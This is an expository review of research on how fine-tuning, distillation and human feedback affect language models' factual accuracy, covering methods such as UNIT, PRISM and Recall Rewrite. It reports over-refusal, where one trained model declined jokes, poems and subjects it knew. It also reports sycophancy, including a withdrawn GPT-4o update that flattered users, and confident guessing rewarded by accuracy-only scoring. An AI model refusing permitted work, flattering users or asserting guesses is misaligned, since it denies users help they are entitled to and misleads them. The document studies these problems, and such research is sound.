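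A fairer comparison would keep the number of refusals the same and change only which questions receive them. Kang and colleagues had done something similar by moving refusals to random questions, and their results support the claim that refusals must match what the particular model knows. Wee and Baghdadi's results are consistent with this claim but can't establish it alone. Their training answers were also all either correct or refusals, whereas a real teacher makes some false statements.

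### Details borrowed from the training data

Fine-tuning can also introduce the wrong details directly. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and other base models on several instruction datasets, some written by people and some by models. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters.

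The researchers compared each token in the fine-tuned models' answers with what the base model would have written at the same point. After LoRA training, the models mostly agreed, differing mainly at the beginnings of sentences and on words such as "However" and "typically". After full fine-tuning, they differed throughout their sentences and on words of every kind.

The additional changes didn't make the answers more accurate. Llama 2 scored higher for factuality and helpfulness after LoRA training on 1,000 examples than after full fine-tuning on 326,000. On medical questions, the LoRA-trained model also beat a version fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples. However, these scores came from GPT-4, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that its ratings showed much of the same preference for style as the crowdworkers' ratings.

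In the more informative human evaluation, Ghosh and colleagues had four experts mark the false or unhelpful phrases in answers from models trained on two human-written datasets. The experts then looked for the same phrases in the training data and judged whether the model had taken them from an example about a related concept. They found such a source for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models and 13.9% of 500 phrases from models trained with LoRA.

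In one case, a user asked for the longest and shortest words in English. The fine-tuned model took parts of its answer from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. In another, a user asked what causes the northern lights. The model gave true but useless information about where to see them, because the training data contained an example on that subject.

The 87% depends on the experts' judgement of what counts as a related concept. Automatic comparisons found a weaker connection, with an average semantic similarity of 0.418 between the false phrases and their supposed sources. Still, the direction of the borrowing agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that new facts interfere most with old facts about similar things. The borrowing also explains how a large set of fluent, correct answers can produce errors, because the model has many plausible details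 to draw on and sometimes attaches them to the wrong subject.

LoRA doesn't always remove this risk. Kaplan and colleagues found that it offered much less protection once the model had learned most of the new facts. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, LoRA probably kept answers accurate because it changed the model so little.

Long training answers caused another kind of error. Ghosh and colleagues trained Llama 2 on LIMA, a set of 1,000 detailed answers, many from online forums where experts reply to questions. The model often began with correct information and then invented more to match the length of its training answers. When GPT-4 shortened those answers to their essentials, the model hallucinated less, although its answers lost some depth. Detailed examples can teach a model to say more of what it knows about a subject, but they teach it to invent details when it knows too little.

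In the published version of the paper, Ghosh and colleagues warn that these results concern instruction tuning, not fine-tuning in general, which can use data designed to teach a skill or a field. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B outperformed all the 7B models they trained, which they attribute to reinforcement learning or better instruction data.

### Why reasoning transfers better

A teacher can pass on skills that its student would not have learned from ordinary chat answers. The most important recent example is reasoning. Developers train the student to reproduce reasoning traces, in which the teacher works through a problem step by step before answering.

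*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested whether the student needs correct traces by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, on traces that ended in wrong answers and then evaluating it on the same questions. A model that had memorised the traces would have repeated the wrong answers, but this model's accuracy rose from about 13% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached after training on correct traces. It had evidently learned how to work through the problems, not just the final answers in the traces.

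This result broadly fits the earlier experiments. In both cases, the student models learned behaviour that recurred across many examples, which was ChatGPT's writing style in 2023 and a teacher's way of reasoning in 2026. They gained few of ChatGPT's facts and did not adopt most of the teacher's wrong conclusions. Better behaviour leads to more correct answers when a model can solve a problem from the information in the prompt, but a model cannot work out an obscure botanist's birth year by reasoning carefully.

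Teacher models can also help small models with facts by supplying written evidence. *DRAG* (2025) used this approach to bring small models to within 2.0–2.5% of GPT-4o on science and medical tests. The small models did best with about 15 pieces of evidence, so this is closer to retrieval than to training on the teacher's answers, and the scores are a poor measure of what the small models would know without the evidence.

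### Factual accuracy in newer distilled models

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) measured factual recall and reasoning separately. It studied mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which a model reads a smaller, carefully selected collection of text. The student was an Olmo 2 model with 1 billion parameters that had already read 4 trillion tokens. The teachers were fine-tuned Olmo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

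The student did not copy answers written by the teacher. It read ordinary text, and at each token it learned partly from the word that actually came next and partly from the probabilities the teacher gave to all possible words:

L = (1 − α) · L_text + α · KL(teacher ‖ student)

L_text is the usual next-token loss, KL is the same divergence as in self-distillation, and α sets how much weight the teacher gets, so α = 0 is ordinary training. When the student started from random parameters, a moderate α improved both reasoning and factual recall. When the student was already trained on 4 trillion tokens, the teacher still improved reasoning, but no setting made the student recall more facts than ordinary training did. He et al. found this with all three teachers.

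They trace the difference to the teacher's uncertainty. They sorted factual questions into five equal groups by how certain the 7B teacher was about the first word of the answer. By the end of pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the group where the teacher was most certain, but only 5% in the group where it was least certain. So the teacher could give little guidance on most of the facts the student had yet to learn.

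He and colleagues found that, with α at 0.5, the push towards the right answer was only about half as strong as in ordinary training for the facts the teacher was least sure of. Self-distillation holds back changes in the same way to protect old facts, but here this slows the learning of new ones.

To remedy this, they use the teacher only for tokens where it is confident and train on the original text everywhere else. With the 7B teacher, the student's reasoning score was 71% higher than after ordinary mid-training, and its factual recall was only one percentage point lower. After fine-tuning, the difference in recall disappeared, while reasoning remained 32% higher.

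A teacher's preferences can be unreliable on factual questions too. In another form of distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities determine which ones training reinforces. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this method would favour a wrong answer over a correct one to the same question. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, the wrong answer was favoured on 35% to 39% of mathematics questions and on 60% to 66% of questions from SuperGPQA, a difficult test of specialist knowledge. The largest teacher, with 32 billion parameters, did worst on SuperGPQA. The paper summed the differences between student and teacher over each whole answer, so the length of an answer may have affected the result as well as its content.

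The 2023 conclusion has therefore held up for general factual knowledge but not for reasoning. Gudibande and colleagues expected that imitation would need far more data or much better base models to work, and developers now have both. Nemotron 3 Ultra alone was trained on millions of solutions written by teacher models. But the newer evidence on facts comes from small student models and from methods different from the original. None of these 2026 experiments tests a current large base model on factual questions before and after training on a strong chatbot's ordinary answers.

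In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues saw a use for imitation when the base model is already strong. The teacher's answers can then teach it how to respond, without the cost of human writers. They also suggested that developers might want to avoid imitating models that contain more knowledge than their own, because the student would learn to guess when it lacks the knowledge behind the teacher's answers.

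## Matching training answers to what the model knows

One of the 1,000 answers in LIMA cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" to support a statement about brain cells. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives this reference as an example of a detail that is probably too obscure for a base model to have learned. A model trained on this answer may learn only to write something that looks like a reference.

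Developers could avoid this by keeping only claims in training answers that the base model could have supplied itself, and training it to refuse when too little is left. Becker and colleagues call methods that keep training answers within the base model's knowledge "knowledge-aligned SFT". Nobody can read a list of known facts from a model's parameters, so these methods differ mainly in how they estimate what the model knows.

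### Training on the model's own answers

The simplest way to estimate what a model knows is to assume it knows whatever it writes from memory. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tried this in *FLAME*, using Llama 2 7B to write biographies. The base model got 39.1% of the facts right from memory and 55.4% with retrieved passages in its prompt. The researchers had it write biographies of 500 people each way and fine-tuned it on each set separately. Although the biographies written with retrieval were more accurate, the model trained on them got 35.7% of the facts right, compared with 37.9% for the model trained on biographies written from memory.

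The damage was much greater with DPO. When training favoured biographies written with retrieval over those written from memory, accuracy fell to 23.5%. When both biographies in each pair came from the model's memory and an automatic fact-checker picked the better one, accuracy rose to 41.6%.

FLAME extends this approach to ordinary instruction data. Lin and colleagues had a fine-tuned model sort 3,200 OpenAssistant instructions into those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. They kept the human answers for the second group. For each instruction in the first group, they showed the base model five similar instructions with human answers and sampled ten answers from it. The table gives the results for biographies written by Llama 2 70B.

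| Training answers | Facts that were true (%) | True facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| All human | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| FLAME's mixture | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Training on human answers made the model write longer biographies, which added about six true facts and 13 false ones. With FLAME, the model kept most of the extra true facts and avoided about half of the extra false ones. It also followed general instructions about as well as the model trained on human answers. But on a separate set of 141 instructions that required knowledge, accuracy didn't improve (54.2%, compared with 54.4% with human answers). The full method also adds preference pairs, chosen for accuracy, in the DPO stage. After both stages, 47.9% of the facts in biographies were true, compared with 42.3% after ordinary SFT and DPO.

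But a model also writes things it doesn't know. Nearly half of the claims in the base model's own biographies were false, and training on such answers trains it to state errors. FLAME also discards any true claim in the human answer that the model knows but didn't include in its own answer.

### Leaving out uncertain claims

Wu and colleagues start from the human answer and cut only the claims that the model is unsure of. Their method, UNIT, uses a measure called claim-conditioned probability (CCP). For each token in a claim, software collects the tokens that the model considers most likely at that point. A second model then judges whether each alternative would keep the meaning of the claim, contradict it or do neither:

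CCP(token) = P(same meaning) ÷ [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

uncertainty(claim) = 1 − ∏ CCP(token)

Suppose an answer says that the obscure botanist was born in 1872. After "was born in", the model's probabilities are 30% for 1872, 20% for 1875, 10% for 1868 and 25% for "London". The calculation leaves out "London" because it doesn't contradict the claim. Its probability reflects uncertainty about whether a year or a place comes next, not about which year is right. The CCP of the token "1872" is its probability divided by the total for the three years, which is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. If every other token in the claim has a CCP of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 50%.

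UNIT removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset, and a language model turns the rest into fluent answers. This cut-off removes as many claims for a model with extensive knowledge as for one with little, although developers can choose a different cut-off.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on LFRQA, a collection of long human-written answers in fields such as medicine and finance. Removing the uncertain claims from these answers raised the model's share of true claims on biographies from 50.2% to 70.5%. The larger Qwen 2.5 14B improved less, from 49.6% to 54.4%. Extra training data helped Llama only when the uncertain claims were removed. Its accuracy on biographies then rose from 59.7% with a tenth of LFRQA to 70.5% with all of it, whereas with the original answers it fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. This harm appeared after only three epochs, as in the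 experiment by Dang and colleagues.

Training on the shorter answers made Llama's answers less informative in most tests. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore correctness, compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on LIMA. On a scale where 50 means equally informative, the score for Llama's biographies fell from 15.6 to 10.0. Qwen's scores fell on biographies but rose on other subjects.

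A second version of UNIT leaves the human answer intact and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure of. If there are more than ten such claims, a general warning replaces the list. The model learns to write the same kind of list for users, who still get the detail and can see which claims to check.

CCP works poorly for reasoning because it takes the earlier text as given. Suppose a model has to work out a = 2 + 2 and then b = a + 1. If it wrongly writes a = 3, the answer b = 4 can still score as nearly certain. Wu and colleagues therefore apply CCP only to requests for information.

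Another method, NOVA, selects whole instruction examples by how familiar the model is with each one, according to *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026). Dropping a whole example is simpler than rewriting it, but also loses any familiar claims the example contains.

These methods test the model once, before training, although fine-tuning can change which facts it recalls. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on facts it already answered correctly some of the time, then tested it again on the rest. Of the facts it had known weakly, 31% moved into a better-known category, compared with 3% of the unknown ones. About a fifth of the highly known facts fell into a lower category. Some of this movement was chance, since repeated tests of an unchanged model also give different results. Li and colleagues then trained the model on the facts it now partly knew, mixed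 with a sample of well-known ones to limit forgetting. They report that this second round increased the knowledge acquired by 24%. Weakly known claims may therefore be worth saving for a later round of training instead of deleting.

### Changing the loss within an answer

PRISM changes how strongly the model learns parts of each training answer, without changing the answer itself. Xu and colleagues first mark the words in each answer that state facts and give every sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for sentences that have less support. A sentence's risk is also at least as high as that of any sentence it relies on. If "She was born in 1872" has a risk of 0.6, then "She was 42 when the war began" has a risk of at least 0.6.

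On the marked words, PRISM adds a second term to the usual SFT loss:

extra loss = risk × −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives the next token of the training answer. The usual loss, −log p, keeps falling as p approaches 100%, while the extra loss rises without limit. If the extra loss has a quarter of the usual loss's weight at some token, their weighted sum is lowest at p = 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. Training then doesn't push the model all the way to certainty, much as with self-distillation.

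PRISM applies the extra loss only when the training token is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability is scaled down. Suppose "1872" has a probability of 80% and a risk of 0.5. Halving its probability leaves 40%, and the alternatives share the other 60% in their existing proportions. If the next most likely year had 10%, it would rise to 30%, so "1872" would stay ahead and the extra loss would apply. If that year had 15%, it would rise to 45% and overtake "1872", so PRISM would use only ordinary SFT for "1872". PRISM therefore makes the model less certain of a doubtful year without making another year its first choice.

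However, the risk scores match the model's knowledge only loosely. They describe how well supported a sentence is, and a model may know a claim scored as risky or not know one scored as safe. Xu and colleagues report better factual scores than with ordinary SFT on several base models, particularly when the extra loss is small. But two of their factual tests gave the model five retrieved passages with each question, and a third checked whether a text agreed with a reference supplied to the model. These tests measure how well a model uses the information it is given more than whether it guesses when it has none.

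### One claim through Recall Rewrite

Becker and colleagues estimate what the base model knows by asking it about each claim in a human answer. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses GPT-5 mini to split the answer into claims and separate those that need knowledge from those that don't, such as opinions or inferences from the prompt. It also counts knowledge that the answer relies on but doesn't state. For example, writing a haiku requires knowing that it has three lines.

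One OpenAssistant volunteer answered the prompt "what is dark matter" with a definition and the estimate that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. GPT-5 mini wrote five questions about that estimate, including a direct question about the percentage. The Qwen3-4B base model answered each question twice, and all ten answers gave 27%.

GPT-5 mini then compared the answers with the claim. To count as known, the claim needed supporting answers on at least two questions and contradicting answers on no more than two. All five questions had answers that contradicted it and none had an answer that supported it, so it counted as unknown. GPT-5 mini removed the percentage from the volunteer's answer and left the definition unchanged.

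The deleted claim was true. Dark matter makes up about 27% of all mass and energy, and the base model had confused that figure with dark matter's share of matter alone. Recall Rewrite avoided training the model on a figure it didn't have but did not correct the confusion.

If too little of an answer remains, the rewriter replaces it with a refusal. In one example, a user quoted a few lines of a song and asked for its title. The human answer correctly named "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model chose U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so the rewriter replaced the training answer with a statement that the model had insufficient information.

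The procedure also makes mistakes. One answer said that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. Another claim already covered Warsaw's status as the capital, so the year was the only new information, but all five questions asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year. Three named the wrong city, each in reply to a different question, and Recall Rewrite deleted the claim. About a fifth of the 8,199 deleted claims had no contradicting answers. They failed only because too few answers counted as support, sometimes for trivial reasons. For example, GPT-5 mini didn't accept "language model" as support for a claim about large language models.

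Applying the procedure to 3,468 prompts cost about $44 in GPT-5 mini fees. At the same rate, the 2.15 million prompts in Olmo 3's chat mixture would cost about $27,000, not counting the cost of sampling the base model's answers. Becker and colleagues think large datasets will need a cheaper way to test knowledge. Questions are also harder to write when an answer combines many facts with reasoning.

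### Fewer false claims, and fewer true ones

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same 3,468 prompts with each method. They also tested Evidence Rewrite, a variation on FLAME in which the base model writes the answer, software checks each claim against Wikipedia, and a language model rewrites the answer using only the supported claims.

They then asked for biographies of 500 people. The percentages of true claims in the table exclude refusals, and the numbers of false claims are approximations calculated from the other figures. The last column gives results for WildHalu, a set of 500 varied subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

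| Method | Refusals | True claims | False claims | True (%) | True on WildHalu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0 | 76.6 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0 | 73.0 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1 | 81.2 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3 | 80.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2 | 84.2 |

Recall Rewrite gave the highest accuracy on both tests. On biographies, it removed more than three quarters of the false claims and half of the true ones. UNIT removed about a third of the false claims and hardly any true ones, so it improved accuracy with almost no loss of coverage, the amount of true information users receive.

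Which method is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. If one false claim cancels out one true claim, only the biographies from Recall Rewrite do more good than harm. If a false claim does 1.5 times as much harm as a true claim does good, as in Kang and colleagues' scoring, a model that refused all 500 requests would score higher than every model in the table. These results are for an extreme case, a small model writing about obscure people. On WildHalu, every method produced mostly true claims.

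FLAME's failure here seems to contradict its developers' results. Model size is a plausible reason. Lin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter base model, and just over half of the facts it wrote from memory were true. A 4-billion-parameter model probably writes more false claims, and training it on its own answers repeats them. Results from Evidence Rewrite support this explanation. Its basic version, which adds little to FLAME except the fact-check and rewriting, raised accuracy on biographies from 34.0% to 37.8%. The full version in the table also has the base model write a longer answer first, so that more claims survive the check. Becker and colleagues also rebuilt FLAME with different software for sorting instructions and finding similar examples, which may have affected its result.

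### How refusals raise the score

Becker and colleagues also report FActScore for each model, counting a refused biography as 100% true. By this measure, standard SFT scores 34.1% and Recall Rewrite 76.4%. Much of the difference comes from the scoring rule, under which a model that refused every biography would score 100%. If the standard model refused to write 252 of the biographies, chosen at random, its score would rise to about 67% without any improvement in the ones it still wrote. Becker and colleagues warn against taking the higher score to mean that the model writes better biographies while answering as often.

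However, the Recall Rewrite model mostly refused to describe people whom the standard SFT model described inaccurately. Of the 252 people it refused to describe, the standard model answered for 248, and for 224 of those, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. The standard model gave a mostly correct account of only one, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the Brazilian president. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest, while the Recall Rewrite model refused to answer.

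Leaving out refusals gives a fairer figure, but the rise from 36.0% to 56.2% still partly reflects which people the Recall Rewrite model wrote about. For the 248 people both models covered, about 49% of the standard SFT model's claims were already correct. About 12 points of the 20-point improvement therefore come from refusing the harder cases, and about 8 from writing more accurate biographies. The Recall Rewrite model made 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims per biography for these people, compared with 14.7 and 15.6 for standard SFT.

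Refusals don't explain all of the improvement. The standard model described Monocle3, a program for analysing genetic data from single cells, as a device implanted in the brain, while the Recall Rewrite model described it correctly. Both models started from the same base model, so the base model probably already had the information and standard SFT failed to bring it out.

### What makes refusal examples work

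Refusal training usually works on whole questions. R-Tuning, which Wu and colleagues cite as an example, trains a model to refuse questions that it answered wrongly. This suits short factual questions, but a long answer usually mixes known and unknown claims, and refusing to answer discards the known ones. Recall Rewrite first deletes individual claims and refuses only when the remaining ones seem insufficient. Because 302 of its training examples became refusals, it is harder to tell whether the deletions or the refusals improved the model.

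Becker and colleagues separated the two in a further experiment. They made three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. Only the claims in the ordinary answers differed. Of the claims that needed knowledge, all were known to the base model in one set, half in another and none in the third.

| Known claims in training answers | Refusals (biographies) | True claims (biographies) | True (%) (biographies) | Refusals (WildHalu) | True (%) (WildHalu) |
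|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 | 97 | 84.7 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 | 45 | 78.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 | 22 | 79.0 |

Almost all of the improvement came between 50% and 100% known claims. A model trained on answers with half known and half unknown claims was hardly more accurate than one trained only on unknown claims. The experiment tested only three levels, so it can't show where accuracy begins to rise between 50% and 100%, or how thorough a filter has to be.

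Refusals also rose from 4 to 214 on biographies, although the number of refusal examples never changed. Kang and colleagues' findings on "I don't know" labels suggest why. When ordinary answers contain only claims the model knows, the prompts paired with refusals are the ones it knows less about, so it can learn to refuse when it lacks knowledge. Adding unknown claims to the ordinary answers removes this pattern, because the model is then also trained to answer prompts when it lacks knowledge.

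Recall Rewrite's large advantage on biographies depended on training on several hundred refusal examples as well as known answers. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusal examples in the main version from 302 to 100, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. Its accuracy fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's 45.1%, and it made 2,989 true claims to UNIT's 5,043. On WildHalu it remained slightly more accurate than UNIT but again made far fewer true claims.

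These results come from one small model and one dataset. The researchers also couldn't keep the length of the training answers constant. Answers averaged 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown set, because the original answers contained fewer unknown claims than known ones.

### When the model misjudges what it knows

A model that refuses selectively has to tell which subjects it knows, and it can mistakenly refuse a subject it knows or answer about one it doesn't. When asked about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, the standard model made 21 claims, all of them true, while the Recall Rewrite model refused to answer. Of the Recall Rewrite model's 55 refusals on WildHalu, eight were about subjects that the standard model described mostly correctly, and 31 were about subjects it described mostly incorrectly.

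The opposite mistake occurs when a model recognises a name but knows little else about it. When asked about Glaceon, a character in the Pokémon games, the Recall Rewrite model correctly identified it as a Pokémon but called it a mix of ice and flying types, when it is purely an ice type. The model also said Glaceon has wings, which it doesn't, and placed it in the wrong generation of the games. Fifteen of the model's claims were false and six were true. Recall Rewrite makes guessing less common, but the remaining guesses can be as bad as before. Across the prompts that both models answered, it made more false claims than the standard model on 78 WildHalu subjects and 22 biographies.

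Questions with no correct answer show the same trade-off. Becker and colleagues used UnknownBench, which mixes ordinary questions with others about invented things or based on false premises. On its set of made-up concepts, the Recall Rewrite model refused 66.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 43.9% for the standard model. But a smaller share of its refusals were justified, 71.4% compared with the standard model's 79.0%. Overall, it handled about four percentage points more of the questions in this set correctly, but about two points fewer on questions with false premises.

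Some unnecessary refusals had nothing to do with knowledge. On a test of following instructions, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Its training data included refusals of such requests, among them "Tell me a funny joke!" In seven cases, the rewriter had replaced an answer with a refusal even though the procedure had removed no claims from it. One of these answers was to a simple logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food that day could have eaten pizza. The rewriter also replaced programming answers with refusals disproportionately often, in many cases after the procedure had removed only a minor claim. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding the rewriter to refuse when no claim has been removed.

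## What human writers and raters put into the data

Recall Rewrite removes facts that the base model doesn't know, but Becker and colleagues designed it to keep the writer's opinions. An answer to "Should gun laws be stricter?" therefore trains the model towards one writer's view, just as an answer to a question about a country's capital trains it towards one city. Raters then add their own preferences when they choose between answers.

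### A model trained on one group's answers

In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) deliberately trained a model to answer as 11 groups. They took questions and answers from 13 Reddit forums, such as AskAGerman and AskConservatives, where anyone may ask a question but only members of the group are supposed to reply. The title of each post became the prompt, and the replies with the most upvotes became the training answers, so both the writers' views and the readers' votes shaped the data. The researchers dropped long replies and replies by people who had posted in several related forums, such as AskALiberal and AskConservatives. That left 11,000 to 20,000 examples per group. For each group, they trained a separate set of added parameters on top of Llama 2 13B.

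When asked for two reputable television news channels, the German version named ZDF and ARD, the American one CNN and Fox News, and the Middle Eastern one Al Jazeera and Al Arabiya. None of these answers is false. On gun laws, the liberal version proposed a national registry and a limit on how many guns a person can own, while the conservative version called for more guns.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the training answers. Each prompt also named the forum, and the name alone may have brought out opinions that Llama 2 had picked up in pre-training. Haller and colleagues don't report how the original model answered the same prompts, and they chose between versions mostly by reading the output. The groups also overlapped. The version trained on women's answers discussed guns as if it were Australian, and "German" means Germans who post on one English-language forum.

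In a numerical test, the models completed the openings of Wikipedia sentences about various groups, and software rated the attitude of each completion. Somewhat unexpectedly, the liberal version had the highest share of negative completions for four of the five race and gender groups. For Black people, its share was 16.9%, compared with 15.0% for the conservative version and 10.0% for the American one. This may be because people on the liberal forum write about discrimination more often, and the software misclassifies such writing as hostile.

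### From ratings to a reward

Developers don't normally sort writers and raters by their views, and there may be few of them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The instructions for labelling training data put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness, while those for the final evaluation put truthfulness first.

A reward model turns such rankings into scores. It gives each answer a number r, and developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

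P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include the reasons for a choice, so an answer's score rises in the same way whether raters preferred its tone or its accuracy.

Suppose raters who can't check the year prefer "She was born in 1872" to "She was probably born in 1872" 55% of the time. The formula fits this with a score difference of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. Developers then train the assistant to raise its score, usually with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the model they started with. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of the assertive version by e^(0.2 ÷ β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to hedge half the time now hedges about 12% of the time. If β is 0.05, it hedges less than 2% of the time.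 The raters' slight preference makes the model assert the year almost every time, even though training has given it no new information about the year.

The same arithmetic applies to opinions. If 70% of raters prefer one side of a political question and 30% the other, the score difference is about 0.85. With β at 0.1, a model that initially gave both views equally often would give the minority's view about once in 4,800 answers.

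*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes. One of these models often put nearly all its probability on a single option where the public was divided. The models differed in more than their feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the raters' influence. All of them date from 2022 or earlier.

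### Confidence and agreement

Raters may prefer an assertive answer partly because they overlook its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023) by having models write answers in a more or less assertive tone and asking crowdworkers to mark the errors. Comparison with more careful checks showed that the crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. An assertive falsehood can therefore be rated higher both because raters like its tone and because they don't notice that it is false.

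Raters also like answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In preference data, they also found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

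This problem continued after 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users. The company traced the fault partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward favouring long, confident answers over accurate ones pushes a model towards detailed fabrication. The argument is theoretical, but it is consistent with how models trained on LIMA's long answers invented details to fill the space.

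### Why tests may reward guessing

Automatic tests can favour confidence too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pre-training makes some false statements unavoidable in a base model, and that the usual way of scoring tests then discourages developers from removing them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

The first half of the argument links writing a statement to judging one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen false ones. A base model can serve as the judge if a statement counts as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

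share of false output ≥ 2 × share misjudged − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as true and their probability in the training data.

Suppose the botanist's birthday never appeared in pre-training. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as false, including the right one. True statements make up half the test, so it misclassifies 50% of the test. No date passes the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

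For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Published references also tend to appear in many places, yet models often invent them. The researchers suggest this is because a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles.

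The proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in an assistant. A program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated as a model of text, so δ would be large. Later training can move a model in this direction. Vempala notes in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, that later training reduces both hallucination and calibration. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less calibrated afterwards.

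The second half of the argument is that false statements survive this training because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' models learned to guess under rewards of this kind. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations.

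A model that guesses can therefore look better than one that makes far fewer mistakes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

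Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If the instructions ask for an answer only when the model is more than 90% confident, a wrong answer should lose 9 points, a correct answer should earn 1, and "I don't know" should score 0. In general, a confidence threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t). They want existing tests to adopt such rules, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test when a dozen better-known ones reward guessing.

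### An experiment with four models

The *Nature* version also tests how scoring affects whether a remedy looks worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise, the model abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are approximate and calculated from the published scores.

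| Model | Correct, no check (%) | Correct, with check (%) | Wrong, no check (%) | Wrong, with check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. If each wrong answer lost a point, the check would raise all four scores.

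When the researchers stated the rule in the question, the check improved every score, even with no penalty for errors. But in the test with no penalty, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the accuracy gains of one to two points don't show that abstaining had become worthwhile.

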